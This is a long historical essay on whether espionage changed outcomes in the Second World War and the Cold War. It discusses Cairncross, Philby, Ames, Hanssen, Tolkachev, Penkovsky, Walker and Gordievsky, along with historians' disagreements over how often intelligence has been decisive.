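Cairncross is often credited with helping the Soviet Union win the Battle of Kursk in July 1943, when the Red Army stopped the last big German offensive in the east. He had been a translator at Bletchley Park, and the decrypts he leaked are said to have revealed the German plan.

Cairncross's first confession, from February 1964, became public in January 2025, when The National Archives released 22 MI5 files about him along with 22 on Blunt and 21 on Philby. According to *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025), he told MI5's Arthur Martin that his Soviet controller first showed real enthusiasm when Cairncross was at Bletchley, and wanted anything that revealed German intentions on the Eastern Front. He said he wrote summaries and did not pass copies of decrypts, although his later memoirs describe smuggling out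 the decrypts themselves. In a second interview he "shamefacedly" admitted taking £100 for information about a German attack on a Russian town. Markson adds that the information influenced the Battle of Kursk, but that seems to be a reporter's gloss and not part of the confession.

Even if Cairncross did report the plan, Soviet commanders had already guessed it. The front line bulged westwards around Kursk, and it was obvious that the Germans might try to cut off the bulge. On 8 April 1943 Zhukov predicted the attack, and four days later Stalin agreed to wait for it behind prepared defences. The best-known Bletchley decrypt about the offensive dates from 25 April, and the British government sent Moscow its own warning, with the source disguised, at the end of the month. Agents in Switzerland, air reconnaissance and prisoners supplied more information.

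A better argument for Cairncross is that his reports would have helped Stalin to wait for the German offensive. Hitler kept postponing it, and some Soviet generals wanted to attack first, but the reports indicated that the Germans were still coming. Stalin may also have trusted them more than the official British warning, since he distrusted Churchill. But the Red Army had more than twice as many men around Kursk as the Germans did, so it would probably have won without Cairncross. His reports may have saved Soviet lives there, which would put them in the second grade, a change in cost.

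### Philby and the Albanian landings

From 1949, MI6 and the CIA sent Albanian exiles home by sea and parachute to start a revolt against the communist government. Albanian troops were often waiting for them. Philby helped coordinate the operations from Washington, and Nicholas Bethell's 1984 book *The Great Betrayal* presented him as the main culprit.

Philby very likely told Moscow about the plans, but the operations were failing for other reasons. The exiles gossiped in their camps in Italy and Greece, where Albania had informers. Philby left Washington in June 1951, yet the failures continued for more than two years. In 1952 the Albanian police captured a radio operator and made him call for more men and supplies, which the CIA sent. Similar operations failed in Poland, where the secret police controlled the supposed resistance movement.

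The confession Philby typed in Beirut in January 1963 doesn't help much because it covers only 1932 to 1940. In conversation he claimed to have stopped spying in 1946, which would clear him of betraying the landings, but he gave no meaningful reason for stopping and fled to Moscow soon afterwards. Blunt's confession in April 1964 was little better, as Martin thought he was still holding something back. The National Archives has since released over 100 more MI5 files, covering 1933 to 1975, though its brief announcement names none of the Five.

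Without Philby, more of the exiles might have survived their first weeks, but small parties of them probably could not have overthrown a government with an army and a large secret police.

### Ames and Hanssen

Ames was in an even better position than Philby to expose agents. From September 1983 he ran the CIA branch that checked Soviet operations for double agents and leaks, so he could see every case involving a Soviet intelligence officer worldwide. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he began on 16 April 1985, when, short of money after a divorce, he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington. In it he asked for $50,000 in return for naming two or three supposed CIA sources. He thought the KGB already controlled these men, so he regarded the information as worthless.

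After the KGB paid him, Ames handed over five to seven pounds of CIA messages in plastic bags on 13 June, without asking for more money. The messages identified more than ten of the best American sources. He later said he did this partly to protect himself, because those sources were the most likely to find out about him and tell the CIA.

Hanssen worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI for most of his career. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, divides his spying into three periods. The first ended because his wife caught him.

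| | Ames | Hanssen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | April 1985 to February 1994 | 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001 |
| Payment | About $2.5 million | At least $571,000 and three diamonds |
| Sources betrayed | At least ten in 1985, of whom at least nine died, and many more later | Dozens, of whom at least three died |
| Other secrets | Arms-control papers, communication methods and the CIA's ways of testing agents | Plans for nuclear war, new weapons technology and spy investigations |

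Ames and Hanssen betrayed some of the same agents, so the losses attributed to each overlap. In October 1985 Hanssen named Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, two KGB officers working for the FBI, whom Ames had already betrayed in June. The Soviets executed both men. They would probably have died even if only one of the two moles had named them. Hanssen's report may still have mattered, because the KGB had to consider whether Ames was a plant, and an independent source naming the same men made that much less likely.

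Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee whom the agency dismissed in 1983, also makes the losses harder to attribute. He sold secrets a few months before Ames did and probably exposed Adolf Tolkachev, the CIA's source on Soviet aircraft radar. More than 20 American operations collapsed in 1985 and 1986, and Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half. The Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* puts Ames's total over nine years at more than 100 operations and at least ten deaths.

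The KGB protected Ames badly at first, and far less carefully than Britain had protected the Enigma secret. It arrested the agents he betrayed so quickly that the CIA could see it had a serious leak. His handlers apologised, saying that their political leaders had felt they had little choice. In 1987 the KGB tried to repair the damage by sending the CIA a false volunteer, Aleksandr Zhomov, with documents that attributed the arrests to good surveillance and luck.

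Ames could also see how much the CIA knew. When the KGB colonel Vitaly Yurchenko defected in August 1985, Ames was one of three officers who questioned him, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said.

### How Soviet-controlled reports reached the White House

After losing its best sources, the CIA needed new ones. Ames had told Moscow which agents the CIA had and how it tested them, so Moscow could supply agents it controlled. Some were genuine CIA agents whom Moscow had forced to cooperate, and others had worked for Moscow all along. They gave the CIA a mixture of true and false material.

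CIA rules allowed officers to circulate reports from doubtful sources if they warned readers of the doubt. Pentagon officials could not check the sources themselves and relied on the CIA's descriptions. Some CIA officers left out the warning even when they suspected that an agent was under Soviet control. They apparently believed that they had removed the false parts and that a warning would make people ignore the rest. The Pentagon was also pressing them for news about Soviet weapons.

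John Deutch, who became the CIA's director in 1995, made the results of the Ames damage assessment public that autumn. Risen, in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, reports that the assessment team examined about 900 reports, of which 95 had gone out without a proper warning. Of those 95, 35 came from agents under Soviet control and 60 from agents whom the CIA had some reason to suspect. Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, called the missing warnings the most troubling of the CIA's shortcomings. He said that three of the 95 reports went to the president, while Senator Arlen Specter counted 11.

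The Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes a letter in which three former CIA directors protested that they could not have known the agents were under Soviet control. That may be true, but some of their subordinates knew or at least suspected it.

Most of the false material exaggerated Soviet and Russian military strength. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) reports that it led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian capability between 1985 and 1994, and quotes Deutch as telling Congress that it had a "substantial role in shaping the debate". There is little evidence for Specter's view that it might have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Deutch found that the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", and a Pentagon review found no purchase that the reports alone had caused. One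 defence official put the cost of speeding up some programmes at about $200 million, less than a thousandth of one year's defence budget.

Deutch also said the team had found no major case in which Soviet negotiators used Ames's material to win an arms-control concession they would not otherwise have got.

The deception may not have helped Moscow even where it worked. American leaders who thought Soviet fighters were better than they were might be more cautious in a crisis, but they would also buy better fighters, in a decade when the Soviet Union couldn't afford to keep up with American spending.

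### Why the Soviet Union collapsed anyway

In a prison interview covered by The Moscow Times' *Ames Secrets Did Not Harm Security*, Ames played down the harm he had done. His claim has some merit as far as the strategic balance is concerned, though he had an obvious reason to make it and his victims' families would disagree.

By the late 1980s, American secrets had little bearing on Moscow's most important decisions. The Soviet government faced empty shops, falling oil revenue and republics that wanted to leave, and its leaders disagreed about whether to reform or use force. CIA documents could not have helped them run the economy. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who headed the KGB's foreign intelligence arm when Ames volunteered and later became head of the whole KGB, probably knew more American secrets than anyone else in the Soviet leadership. In August 1991 he helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev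 to save the Soviet state, but it failed within three days and hastened the state's collapse.

The moles gave Moscow a great victory over American intelligence, but it had no visible effect on the outcome of the Cold War. Deutch said the agents' deaths made it harder for the United States to understand how far Soviet military technology had declined and how Gorbachev stood with the hard-liners. Better information might have led Washington to cut its defence budget sooner. But it still had other sources, including satellites, diplomats and an increasingly free Soviet press, and CIA analysts warned in April 1991 that a coup was possible.

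### What the losses would have meant in a war

The same leaks could have been far more serious in a European war. The United States would have entered it with hardly any human sources in Moscow on Soviet leaders' intentions. It would also have received reports from Soviet-controlled agents whom some of its officers trusted. Those agents spread a vague impression of strength in peacetime, but during a war one false report about where an attack was coming could have put several divisions in the wrong place, as false reports from British-controlled agents did to German forces in 1944.

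Hanssen's documents on American strategy in a nuclear war were potentially worse. If they helped the Soviet Union to find the leaders and headquarters that would direct a counter-attack, it might have hoped to destroy them first. The United States would have changed its plans if it had known about the leak, but it did not identify Hanssen until late 2000. Even so, a Soviet first strike would have been extremely risky. American missile submarines could have retaliated from the ocean, and nothing Hanssen is known to have sold would have let the Soviet navy find them all. (John Walker's ring, which sold the keys to US Navy ciphers, was a greater danger at sea.)

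So the moles might have been decisive in a conventional war, and were less likely to have been in a nuclear one. How much this matters depends on how likely war was. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a major war between 1985 and 1991, and the leaks would have raised the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. They would then have raised the overall chance of fighting and losing such a war by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 of a percentage point. That increase is small, but the harm would have been very large if war had come.

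### The damage done by suspicion

A service can also hurt itself by looking for moles who aren't there. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had been a close friend of Philby's. After Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in December 1961, Angleton became convinced that there was a second mole. Golitsyn said that the KGB had an agent in the CIA whose name began with K and who had served in Germany. He also predicted that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him.

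That prediction made every later defector look like a fraud. When Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, the CIA locked him up for more than three years before deciding that he was probably genuine. According to *Cold Warrior*, Tom Mangold's 1991 biography of Angleton, the hunt put about 40 CIA officers under suspicion and led to formal investigations of 14. It found no mole among them, but several lost their careers, and Congress later compensated some of them. For years the CIA also turned away or neglected Soviet volunteers, much as a real mole would have wanted.

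The arithmetic of a mole hunt resembles that of a warning before an attack. Suppose a service has 5,000 officers, one of whom is a mole, and a clue fits the mole and 1% of everyone else. The service then has about 51 suspects, each with a 2% chance of being guilty. A second, independent clue of the same quality would leave the mole and an average of 0.5 innocent officers, so each remaining suspect would be about 67% likely to be guilty. Golitsyn's clues were much vaguer, and if there was no mole, any number of them would have led only to innocent people.

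Angleton's failure discredited mole hunting, which probably helped Ames. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the Howard case in 1986 found "a fundamental inability" in the CIA's Soviet division to imagine that one of its own officers might be a spy. The FBI made a similar mistake in the 1990s. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, despite information that the mole might be one of them.

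The CIA and the FBI could have looked harder without being as suspicious as Angleton. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and paid cash for a $540,000 house. Checking how he could afford it would have taken little time or money and ruined nobody's career. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could log these searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after someone had made an accusation.

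## Spying on a rival's weapons during the Cold War

Several of the agents whom Ames and Hanssen betrayed had been telling the Americans about Soviet weapons. Knowing how an enemy's radar works can save an aircraft in a war, but in peacetime it mainly changes budgets. A government that knows what its rival is building can direct its research at real weaknesses and avoid paying for defences against weapons that don't exist. It can also hold firm in a crisis if it knows the other side is weaker than it pretends to be.

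### The price of not knowing

Between 1955 and 1957 the US Air Force produced estimates of 700 to 800 Soviet long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union never deployed more than 150. Missiles caused a bigger scare, which began in 1957 when Moscow announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) calls the Soviet missile programme the "most critical and elusive" problem of the CIA's first twenty years of strategic research. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. By late 1961 photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, had shown that the Soviets had deployed only a few ICBMs and were waiting for a better model.

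Michael Herman, a former British intelligence officer, traces American missile deployments in Europe and Kennedy's larger missile programme partly to mistaken estimates of a missile gap that did not exist, in his essay in *Did intelligence matter in the Cold War?* (Herman, McDonald and Mastny, 2006). The Soviet Union then responded with a build-up of its own.

Suppose a government builds as many missiles as its rival might plausibly have. If the rival has 50, but analysts can say only that the number is between 30 and 300, the government builds 300. If satellites narrow the range to between 45 and 60, it builds 60, and the rival has much less to fear.

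Kennedy's government used the correct count immediately, taking a firmer line in the autumn of 1961 with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had been boasting about his missiles while pressing the West to leave Berlin.

### Penkovsky and the missiles in Cuba

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had trouble getting anyone to accept his secrets. In 1960 he gave letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman before he reached Western intelligence. The CIA and MI6 then jointly handled him as an agent for a little over a year, meeting him when he travelled to the West with Soviet delegations. He reportedly supplied 10,000 documents and photographs.

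He did not warn them about Cuba. Ben Fischer, a CIA historian, says in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that only a few people at the top in Moscow knew about the plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. In September 1962 the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that the Soviets were unlikely to do this because it would be too reckless for them. John McCone, the agency's director, disagreed and insisted on flights over western Cuba. On 14 October a U-2 high-altitude spy plane took 928 photographs that revealed the launch sites.

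Penkovsky's documents helped analysts interpret the photographs. At one of his first meetings he had handed over the operating manual for the SS-4, a medium-range missile. Analysts could compare the equipment in the photographs with the manual, then estimate what the missiles could hit and how soon crews could fire them. These estimates mattered because Kennedy was choosing between an immediate air strike and a blockade, which would take longer to work. According to the preface of the CIA's (1992) volume of documents from the crisis, many evaluations of the missile threat drew on Penkovsky's material, code-named IRONBARK.

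*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), an article in the CIA's journal, calls Penkovsky's missile data "critical" during the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer calls the SS-4 manual his "sole contribution". One manual could have been critical, but the photographs of the missile sites mattered more. Without them, Kennedy might have learned of the missiles only when Khrushchev announced them, with the sites ready to fire. He would still have known about the missiles without the manual, and analysts who had seen the SS-4 on parade in Moscow could probably have identified it, though they would have been less sure how many days Kennedy had before the sites were ready.

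Penkovsky could provide no more intelligence once the crisis became public, because the KGB arrested him on 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the blockade. According to Weapons and Warfare, the CIA learned only on 2 November that it had probably lost him. No source could have told either side how the other would respond. Vojtech Mastny, a historian of the Warsaw Pact, points out that Khrushchev could not have stolen the American plan before he sent the missiles, because the Americans devised it after discovering them.

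### Tolkachev's radars

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, had even more trouble volunteering than Penkovsky. In January 1977 he approached a man at a petrol station who happened to be the CIA's chief in Moscow. He tried again several times, but headquarters feared a KGB trap and refused to answer until early 1978.

According to Royden, Tolkachev checked secret documents out of the institute's library, carried them home under his coat at lunchtime and photographed them with a camera clamped to the back of a chair. In June 1980 he delivered almost 200 rolls of film at a single meeting. His material covered the radars and aiming systems of Soviet fighters, new surface-to-air missiles, and tests of how well Soviet radars resisted jamming.

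A jammer sends out signals that hide a target from radar or make it appear in the wrong place, so its designer needs to know how the radar separates real echoes from false ones. Satellite photographs can't show this, so without a spy, engineers must either prepare for several possible radars or wait until the real one is in service and record its signals. In 1980, the CIA judged that it had never before obtained such detail on Soviet surface-to-air missiles until years after their deployment.

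In December 1979 the Defense Department reported that the Air Force had completely reversed direction on an electronics package for one of its latest fighters. This is presumably the "180-degree turnabout" on a $70 million radar described in The Washington Post's *How a ‘billion dollar spy’ stole Soviet secrets* (2015). The military also said the spy had saved it at least 18 months of work on countermeasures, and as much as five years on one system.

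### Where the $2 billion came from

The most famous dollar figure in the case is less reliable. The CIA asked the Air Force roughly how much Tolkachev had saved it in research and development, and the Air Force answered "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion". *The Billion Dollar Spy*, the CIA's review of David Hoffman's book about him, dates this estimate to mid-1980, only two years into his spying. At that point, the Air Force had not yet looked at 179 of his rolls of film.

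Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the $2 billion figure. The $70 million radar accounts for 3.5% of it, so the rest would require about 28 more reversals of that size, or large savings from finishing work early. Keeler's *Verifying Tolkachev* gives a figure of more than $1 billion, but for procurement rather than research.

The $2 billion estimate has the same weakness as the savings that Soviet ministries claimed from stolen technology, because both came from recipients who were pleased with the material and did not have to show how they calculated its value. But even if the estimate was ten times too high, Tolkachev was still a bargain, since the CIA had set aside a little over $1 million for him by the end of 1983.

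His information would also have been useful in a war. An air force cannot replace its radars overnight, the way a navy can change a cipher key. The CIA thought the Soviets would need eight to ten years to field new technology even if they discovered the leak. American analysts were still using his material around 1990, five years after his arrest.

Royden writes that Tolkachev's secrets could have meant the difference between victory and defeat. The closest test came in 1991, when coalition aircraft quickly overwhelmed Iraq's air defences, many of them Soviet-made. This is weak evidence of the secrets' value, because Iraq had older equipment, worse training and far fewer aircraft than the Soviet Union. An air war in Europe would have been much closer, which is a reason to think the secrets would have mattered more there.

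### Walker's key lists

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a key list, which gave the next month's settings for a cipher machine. To read a message, the Soviets needed the settings and either a machine or exact knowledge of how one worked.

The Soviets soon had both the machine and the keys for the KW-7, the cipher machine that American forces used most. Walker supplied a key list in January 1968, and later that month North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Decade Spy*, the Navy knew about the captured machine but assumed its messages were safe as long as the Soviets lacked the keys. That was a reasonable assumption about the cipher, but the Navy wrongly trusted that nobody was selling the keys.

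Walker left the Navy in 1976, but by then he had recruited another radioman, Jerry Whitworth, who kept up the supply until 1983. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after his former wife reported him. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB defector whom Ames had helped question, said the ring had let the Soviets read more than a million messages, which is about 160 a day over 17 years.

There had been signs of a leak. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers* mentions Soviet ships that repeatedly appeared at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Richard Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, suspected a problem from the early 1970s but had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk, much as Dönitz's experts had blamed spies.

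### What the keys would have been worth in a war

*Ultra and the Walker Case* compares Walker's keys with Ultra and argues that such a source could decide who won a war. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because Bletchley Park worked out new keys for itself, while the KGB had to wait for Walker's deliveries, which their arrangements limited to two a year. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010) infers that the Soviets could have had current keys for only a couple of months a year. Walker said that he mostly supplied old ones. He had an obvious reason to play down his crime, but old keys would still have opened messages that the Soviets had recorded earlier, so his claim is compatible with a total of a million messages.

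An enemy can learn how a fleet plans and fights from old messages, but the Soviets needed current keys to learn where the fleet was. Those keys would have been extremely valuable at the start of a war. According to the summary of Major Laura Heath's thesis, which Schneier reproduces in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, one compromised system carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. If the Soviet Union had planned to attack, it could also have chosen a month for which it already had the keys.

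But the supply of keys would have been hard to keep up, because the Soviet embassy would have closed and Whitworth might have been on a ship in the Pacific. Unless the Soviets had stockpiled future keys, their advantage would probably have lasted weeks. In that time they might have sunk several aircraft carriers, or many of the ships taking reinforcements to Europe. It is much less likely that they could have disarmed the United States, because its missile submarines received orders on patrol but hardly ever transmitted, and reading an order doesn't necessarily reveal where the submarine is.

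Officials described the damage differently depending on their purpose. A month after the arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, reassured the public that the Navy had the problem "bounded". Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, later said no sentence could atone for the damage. He had more information by then, including Yurchenko's, but he was also arguing for a severe punishment.

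The Vietnam War was the only real opportunity to see the keys' effect in practice, and the evidence from it is inconclusive. Oleg Kalugin, who first managed Walker for the KGB, said that North Vietnam benefited. But Boris Solomatin, who recruited him, said the KGB passed on very little, and only in general terms, to protect Walker. *Ultra and Walkers* suggests that a leak might explain why American commandos found the Son Tay prison camp empty, but the prisoners had left in July 1970, four months before the raid, apparently because a nearby river threatened to flood.

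Walker's keys could therefore have helped Moscow in a war, but that war never came. The Independent reports that Walker dismissed the Cold War as a "farce" in his memoir, but apologised for what his spying might have done to American forces in a real war.

### Gordievsky and the war scare of 1983

Some intelligence is most useful for preventing a war. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for MI6, told the British about it. Moscow wanted its officers to report details such as how many lights were on at government ministries late at night. Gordievsky said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent in alarming reports because headquarters had asked for them, so the KGB's own requests were adding to its fears.

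In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier. Using Gordievsky's reports and other material, British analysts concluded in early 1984 that the Soviets had genuinely feared an American first strike and had gone on some kind of alert during the exercise. Herman thinks this assessment influenced President Reagan's move that year from talk of an "evil empire" to a more moderate tone.

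The British assessment probably came too late to prompt Reagan's best-known conciliatory speech, which he gave on 16 January 1984. Gordievsky's earlier reports could have helped, but Reagan also faced an election and felt stronger because new American missiles were arriving in Europe. He had already written in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets were "paranoid about being attacked". Gordievsky probably made him surer of a change he was already considering.

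Historians still disagree about how dangerous 1983 was. Mastny found no alarm in the Soviet general staff and no notable precautions during Able Archer. He suspects that lower-ranking officers added so many caveats to their reports that the leaders never faced an agonising decision. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

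Evidence released since Mastny wrote suggests that the danger was probably greater than he thought. In a 1990 report made public in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board said the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". Documents published in 2021 describe Soviet air units in East Germany preparing nuclear bombs for immediate use. These were serious precautions, but Soviet leaders do not seem to have come close to ordering a strike. The danger came from the chance of an accident or a misread signal. Even if the risk of war was only one in a thousand, softening a speech or changing an exercise was a very small sacrifice to reduce it.

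### Did spying keep the peace?

Kenneth McDonald, a former chief historian of the CIA, credits satellites with much of the stability of the later Cold War, arguing that they reduced the fear of surprise attack on both sides and made arms control possible. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarine tubes but not missiles inside a factory. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Herman adds that American presidents never believed they were about to suffer another Pearl Harbor, though nobody knows whether the warning system would have worked.

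Photographs helped US agencies count Soviet weapons but did not settle what Moscow wanted them for. For about thirty years, the US Air Force argued that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while the CIA, which had the same photographs, usually disagreed.

Spying also caused trouble. The Soviet Union and its allies shot down more than twenty American aircraft between 1947 and 1960, at least a dozen of which were collecting intelligence. The loss of a U-2 in May 1960 led to the collapse of a summit in Paris. In 1967 Soviet intelligence gave Egypt a false report that Israel was about to attack Syria, which helped start the Six-Day War.

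Mastny doubts that Soviet intelligence ever changed the course of the Cold War, but one of his examples suggests that spying sometimes calmed tensions. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–61, a French traitor revealed that the Western allies had not ruled out using force, including a nuclear explosion as a demonstration. This left Khrushchev less certain that he could safely cut off their access to the city, and he backed down. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and Soviet leaders were more willing to believe stolen information than what Western governments told them. Solomatin similarly claimed that Walker's documents had helped prevent nuclear war by showing Moscow what the Americans really intended. His argument is plausible, although he was defending his most famous case.

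However, knowing more about a rival's weapons does not always ease tensions. The Americans did not know in 1962 that the Soviets also had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, or that Moscow later removed them. Mastny thinks this ignorance preserved enough trust for the two sides to agree on a partial nuclear test ban in 1963.

The effect of learning a secret also depends on whether it reveals the number of a rival's weapons or their location. A satellite that counts missile silos also records where they are, and in the 1970s American strategists worried a great deal that more accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles on the ground. McDonald approvingly quotes the writer Thomas Powers, who thought great powers could avoid catastrophe if they were "not too good at hiding" the secrets that matter. This is true of the size of their arsenals but not of the location of their missile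 submarines, which discouraged a first strike because neither side could find all of the other's. A spy who had discovered how to find them might have made nuclear war more likely.

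## How often espionage has been decisive

The Cold War never became a major war, where stolen weapons secrets would have mattered most. Historians trying to judge how often intelligence is decisive have therefore mostly studied battles, and their conclusions differ widely.

### Kahn, Keegan and Hastings

In 1851 Edward Creasy chose the fifteen battles, from Marathon to Waterloo, that he thought had done most to shape the world. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that intelligence had driven the outcome of only one of them, Rome's victory over Carthage at the Metaurus River in 207 BC. The Romans had captured a letter telling Hannibal where his brother Hasdrubal planned to meet him. They combined two armies and destroyed Hasdrubal's before it reached the meeting place.

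Kahn counted only one in fifteen, but someone less strict might add the Spanish Armada of 1588, since Queen Elizabeth's spies had followed its preparation. Creasy's list also ends before radio. Kahn thought radio made intelligence important because commanders could, for the first time, regularly hear the enemy's orders in large numbers and soon enough to act on them. But he believed the Allies would have won the Second World War with the worst intelligence, even if the Axis had the best.

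John Keegan, a British military historian, reached a similar conclusion in his 2003 book *Intelligence in War*, which runs from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet to the Second World War. He argued that force decides wars and that in combat "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". The intelligence historian Michael Warner, reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, found this reasonable but hardly new, since Kahn had called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" in 1991. Warner's main objection to this part of the book was that Keegan wrote about commanders and left out the intelligence that national leaders use to make policy. The Zimmermann telegram would hardly count as intelligence if the term covered only what commanders use.

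A better objection, from a Hoover Institution review, is that Keegan's cases can support the opposite conclusion. In the Shenandoah Valley in 1862, Stonewall Jackson held off much larger Union forces for as long as he knew the ground better than they did. Keegan took Jackson's eventual failure as proof that knowledge cannot beat numbers, but Jackson had been beating larger forces until then. The review also criticises Keegan's method. If a historian breaks a battle into dozens of causes, no single cause will look very important, whether it is intelligence, guns or willpower.

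The most quoted estimate comes from Max Hastings, who writes in *The Secret War* that "perhaps one thousandth of one percent" of the secret material collected in the Second World War helped to change results on the battlefield. In the next sentence, which Jablow quotes in *'The Secret War'* (2016), Hastings adds that this fraction was so valuable that war leaders begrudged no life or sum of money spent to get it.

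Hastings's fraction is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but it can be applied to the number of German signals the Allies read. In a lecture that Hitchcock published in *The Intelligence Revolution* (1991), Hinsley said that from the end of 1942 they were reading 3,000 to 4,000 a day. That comes to about 3 million by the end of the war in Europe, and one thousandth of one percent of 3 million is 30. If 30 messages each helped to change the result of a battle, intelligence had an enormous effect on the war.

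Hastings's views on cost fit this reading. Stoffer (2016), in *The secret side of World War II*, reports a lecture in which Hastings said that most of the $500 million the United States spent on signals intelligence was wasted. HistoryNet, which gives that sum as the annual figure, reports that he also accepts that this spending was the country's most cost-effective investment of the war. Both can be true, because nobody knew beforehand which messages would matter. A review on the site Mal Warwick on Books lists four cases in which Hastings thinks intelligence was decisive, namely the Atlantic, Midway, Kursk and the deception before the Normandy landings. Although Hastings is a sceptic, this list is generous, since intelligence was probably not decisive in the Atlantic or at Kursk.

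### Elder's five battles

Gregory Elder wrote his 2006 article partly to answer Keegan. He argued that intelligence can let a weaker force win, and gave five examples, including Bull Run and Midway.

The third was Tannenberg, in August 1914, where one German army faced two Russian armies, each about its own size. The Russians had trouble with their ciphers and sent many orders by radio in plain language. The Germans intercepted one message showing that the Russian First Army, to the north, needed at least three days to join the Second, and another giving the Second Army's positions and planned route. They could therefore turn nearly their whole force against the Second Army without worrying about an attack from behind. They captured 95,000 men, killed or wounded about 30,000, and suffered fewer than 20,000 casualties themselves.

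Tannenberg is probably Elder's best case after Midway. The intercepts made a very risky German plan much safer, though they were not the source of the plan, since the Germans had already begun moving a corps south by rail. Without the intercepts, the Germans might have kept more troops facing north and won a smaller victory, or none. Elder also treats the battle as the first of the blows that led to the Russian Revolution. That is much harder to show, because Russia fought on for three more years and had many other reasons to collapse.

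Inchon, the fourth case, fits his argument less well. Before the American landing there in September 1950, naval officer Eugene Clark spent about two weeks on nearby islands with a team of local fishermen and partisans. He tested the mud flats at the first choice of landing site and found that they would not support fully equipped marines, so the planners changed the landing. This may have prevented a disaster. But testing mud flats is closer to scouting than to espionage, and the Americans greatly outnumbered the defenders at Inchon.

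The last case is the Israeli air strike that opened the Six-Day War on 5 June 1967. Israel had about 200 aircraft and Egypt 430. Over the previous two years, Israeli agents, some of them working as chefs, had studied every Egyptian air base. They learned when the radar controllers changed shifts, when the pilots got up and when senior officers would be away. Israel struck when the Egyptians were least able to respond and destroyed about three-quarters of Egypt's air force within hours.

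Good intelligence clearly made Israel's 1967 victory faster and reduced its losses. Elder's view that Israel would probably have lost without it is doubtful, because in May 1967 the CIA had told President Johnson that Israel could defend itself against Arab attacks on every front at once. The Israeli air force also caught enemy planes parked in the open, and would have done great damage even without knowing when the pilots ate breakfast.

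By a stricter standard than Elder's, intelligence was decisive at Midway, may have been at Tannenberg and Bull Run, and probably wasn't in his other two cases. Elder was trying to show that intelligence *can* be decisive, and one good case is enough for that. His five cases don't show how often it is, because he chose them for their results.

### Why nobody can state a rate

Nearly every list of espionage cases is skewed because writers choose cases where something dramatic followed. They leave out the thousands of agents who reported nothing useful for years. The failures that get attention, often from official inquiries, are usually spectacular.

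Secrecy also biases the record, though the direction is hard to judge. Services won't reveal their best results while they are still using the methods that produced them, but they can also hide their failures. Researchers therefore can't assume that the hidden cases resemble the known ones.

Agencies also have a reason to exaggerate. *Transforming U.S. Intelligence* describes how American agencies congratulated themselves on predicting China's first nuclear test, but a later review found that they had been wrong about everything except the timing. Outsiders can rarely check such claims. The New York Review of Books attributes the many doubtful claims about the Second World War to the difficulty of measuring secret work.

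Even with a complete and honest record, the rate would depend on what one counts. In this invented example, the same four decisive operations took place in three wars and relied on 100 documents between them:

| What one counts | Total | Decisive | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous cases | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Wars | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Operations | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Documents | 10 million | 100 | 0.001% |

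The last rate is Hastings's fraction, and the first is high enough to be consistent with Elder's view. Hastings and Elder could therefore seem to disagree completely even if they agreed about every case.

A government deciding whether to run one more agent should use the rate for operations, and it should expect little from any one of them. The rate for wars is more useful for judging whether spying has altered the course of history. If the archives revealed two more decisive operations, the rate for operations would rise only from 0.4% to 0.6%, but the rate for wars would rise from 15% to 25% if the two operations belonged to different wars not already counted as having a decisive one.

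None of these counts can account for secrets that matter only in bulk, such as the Atlantic U-boat positions the Allies obtained, because hardly any of those secrets would qualify as decisive on its own.

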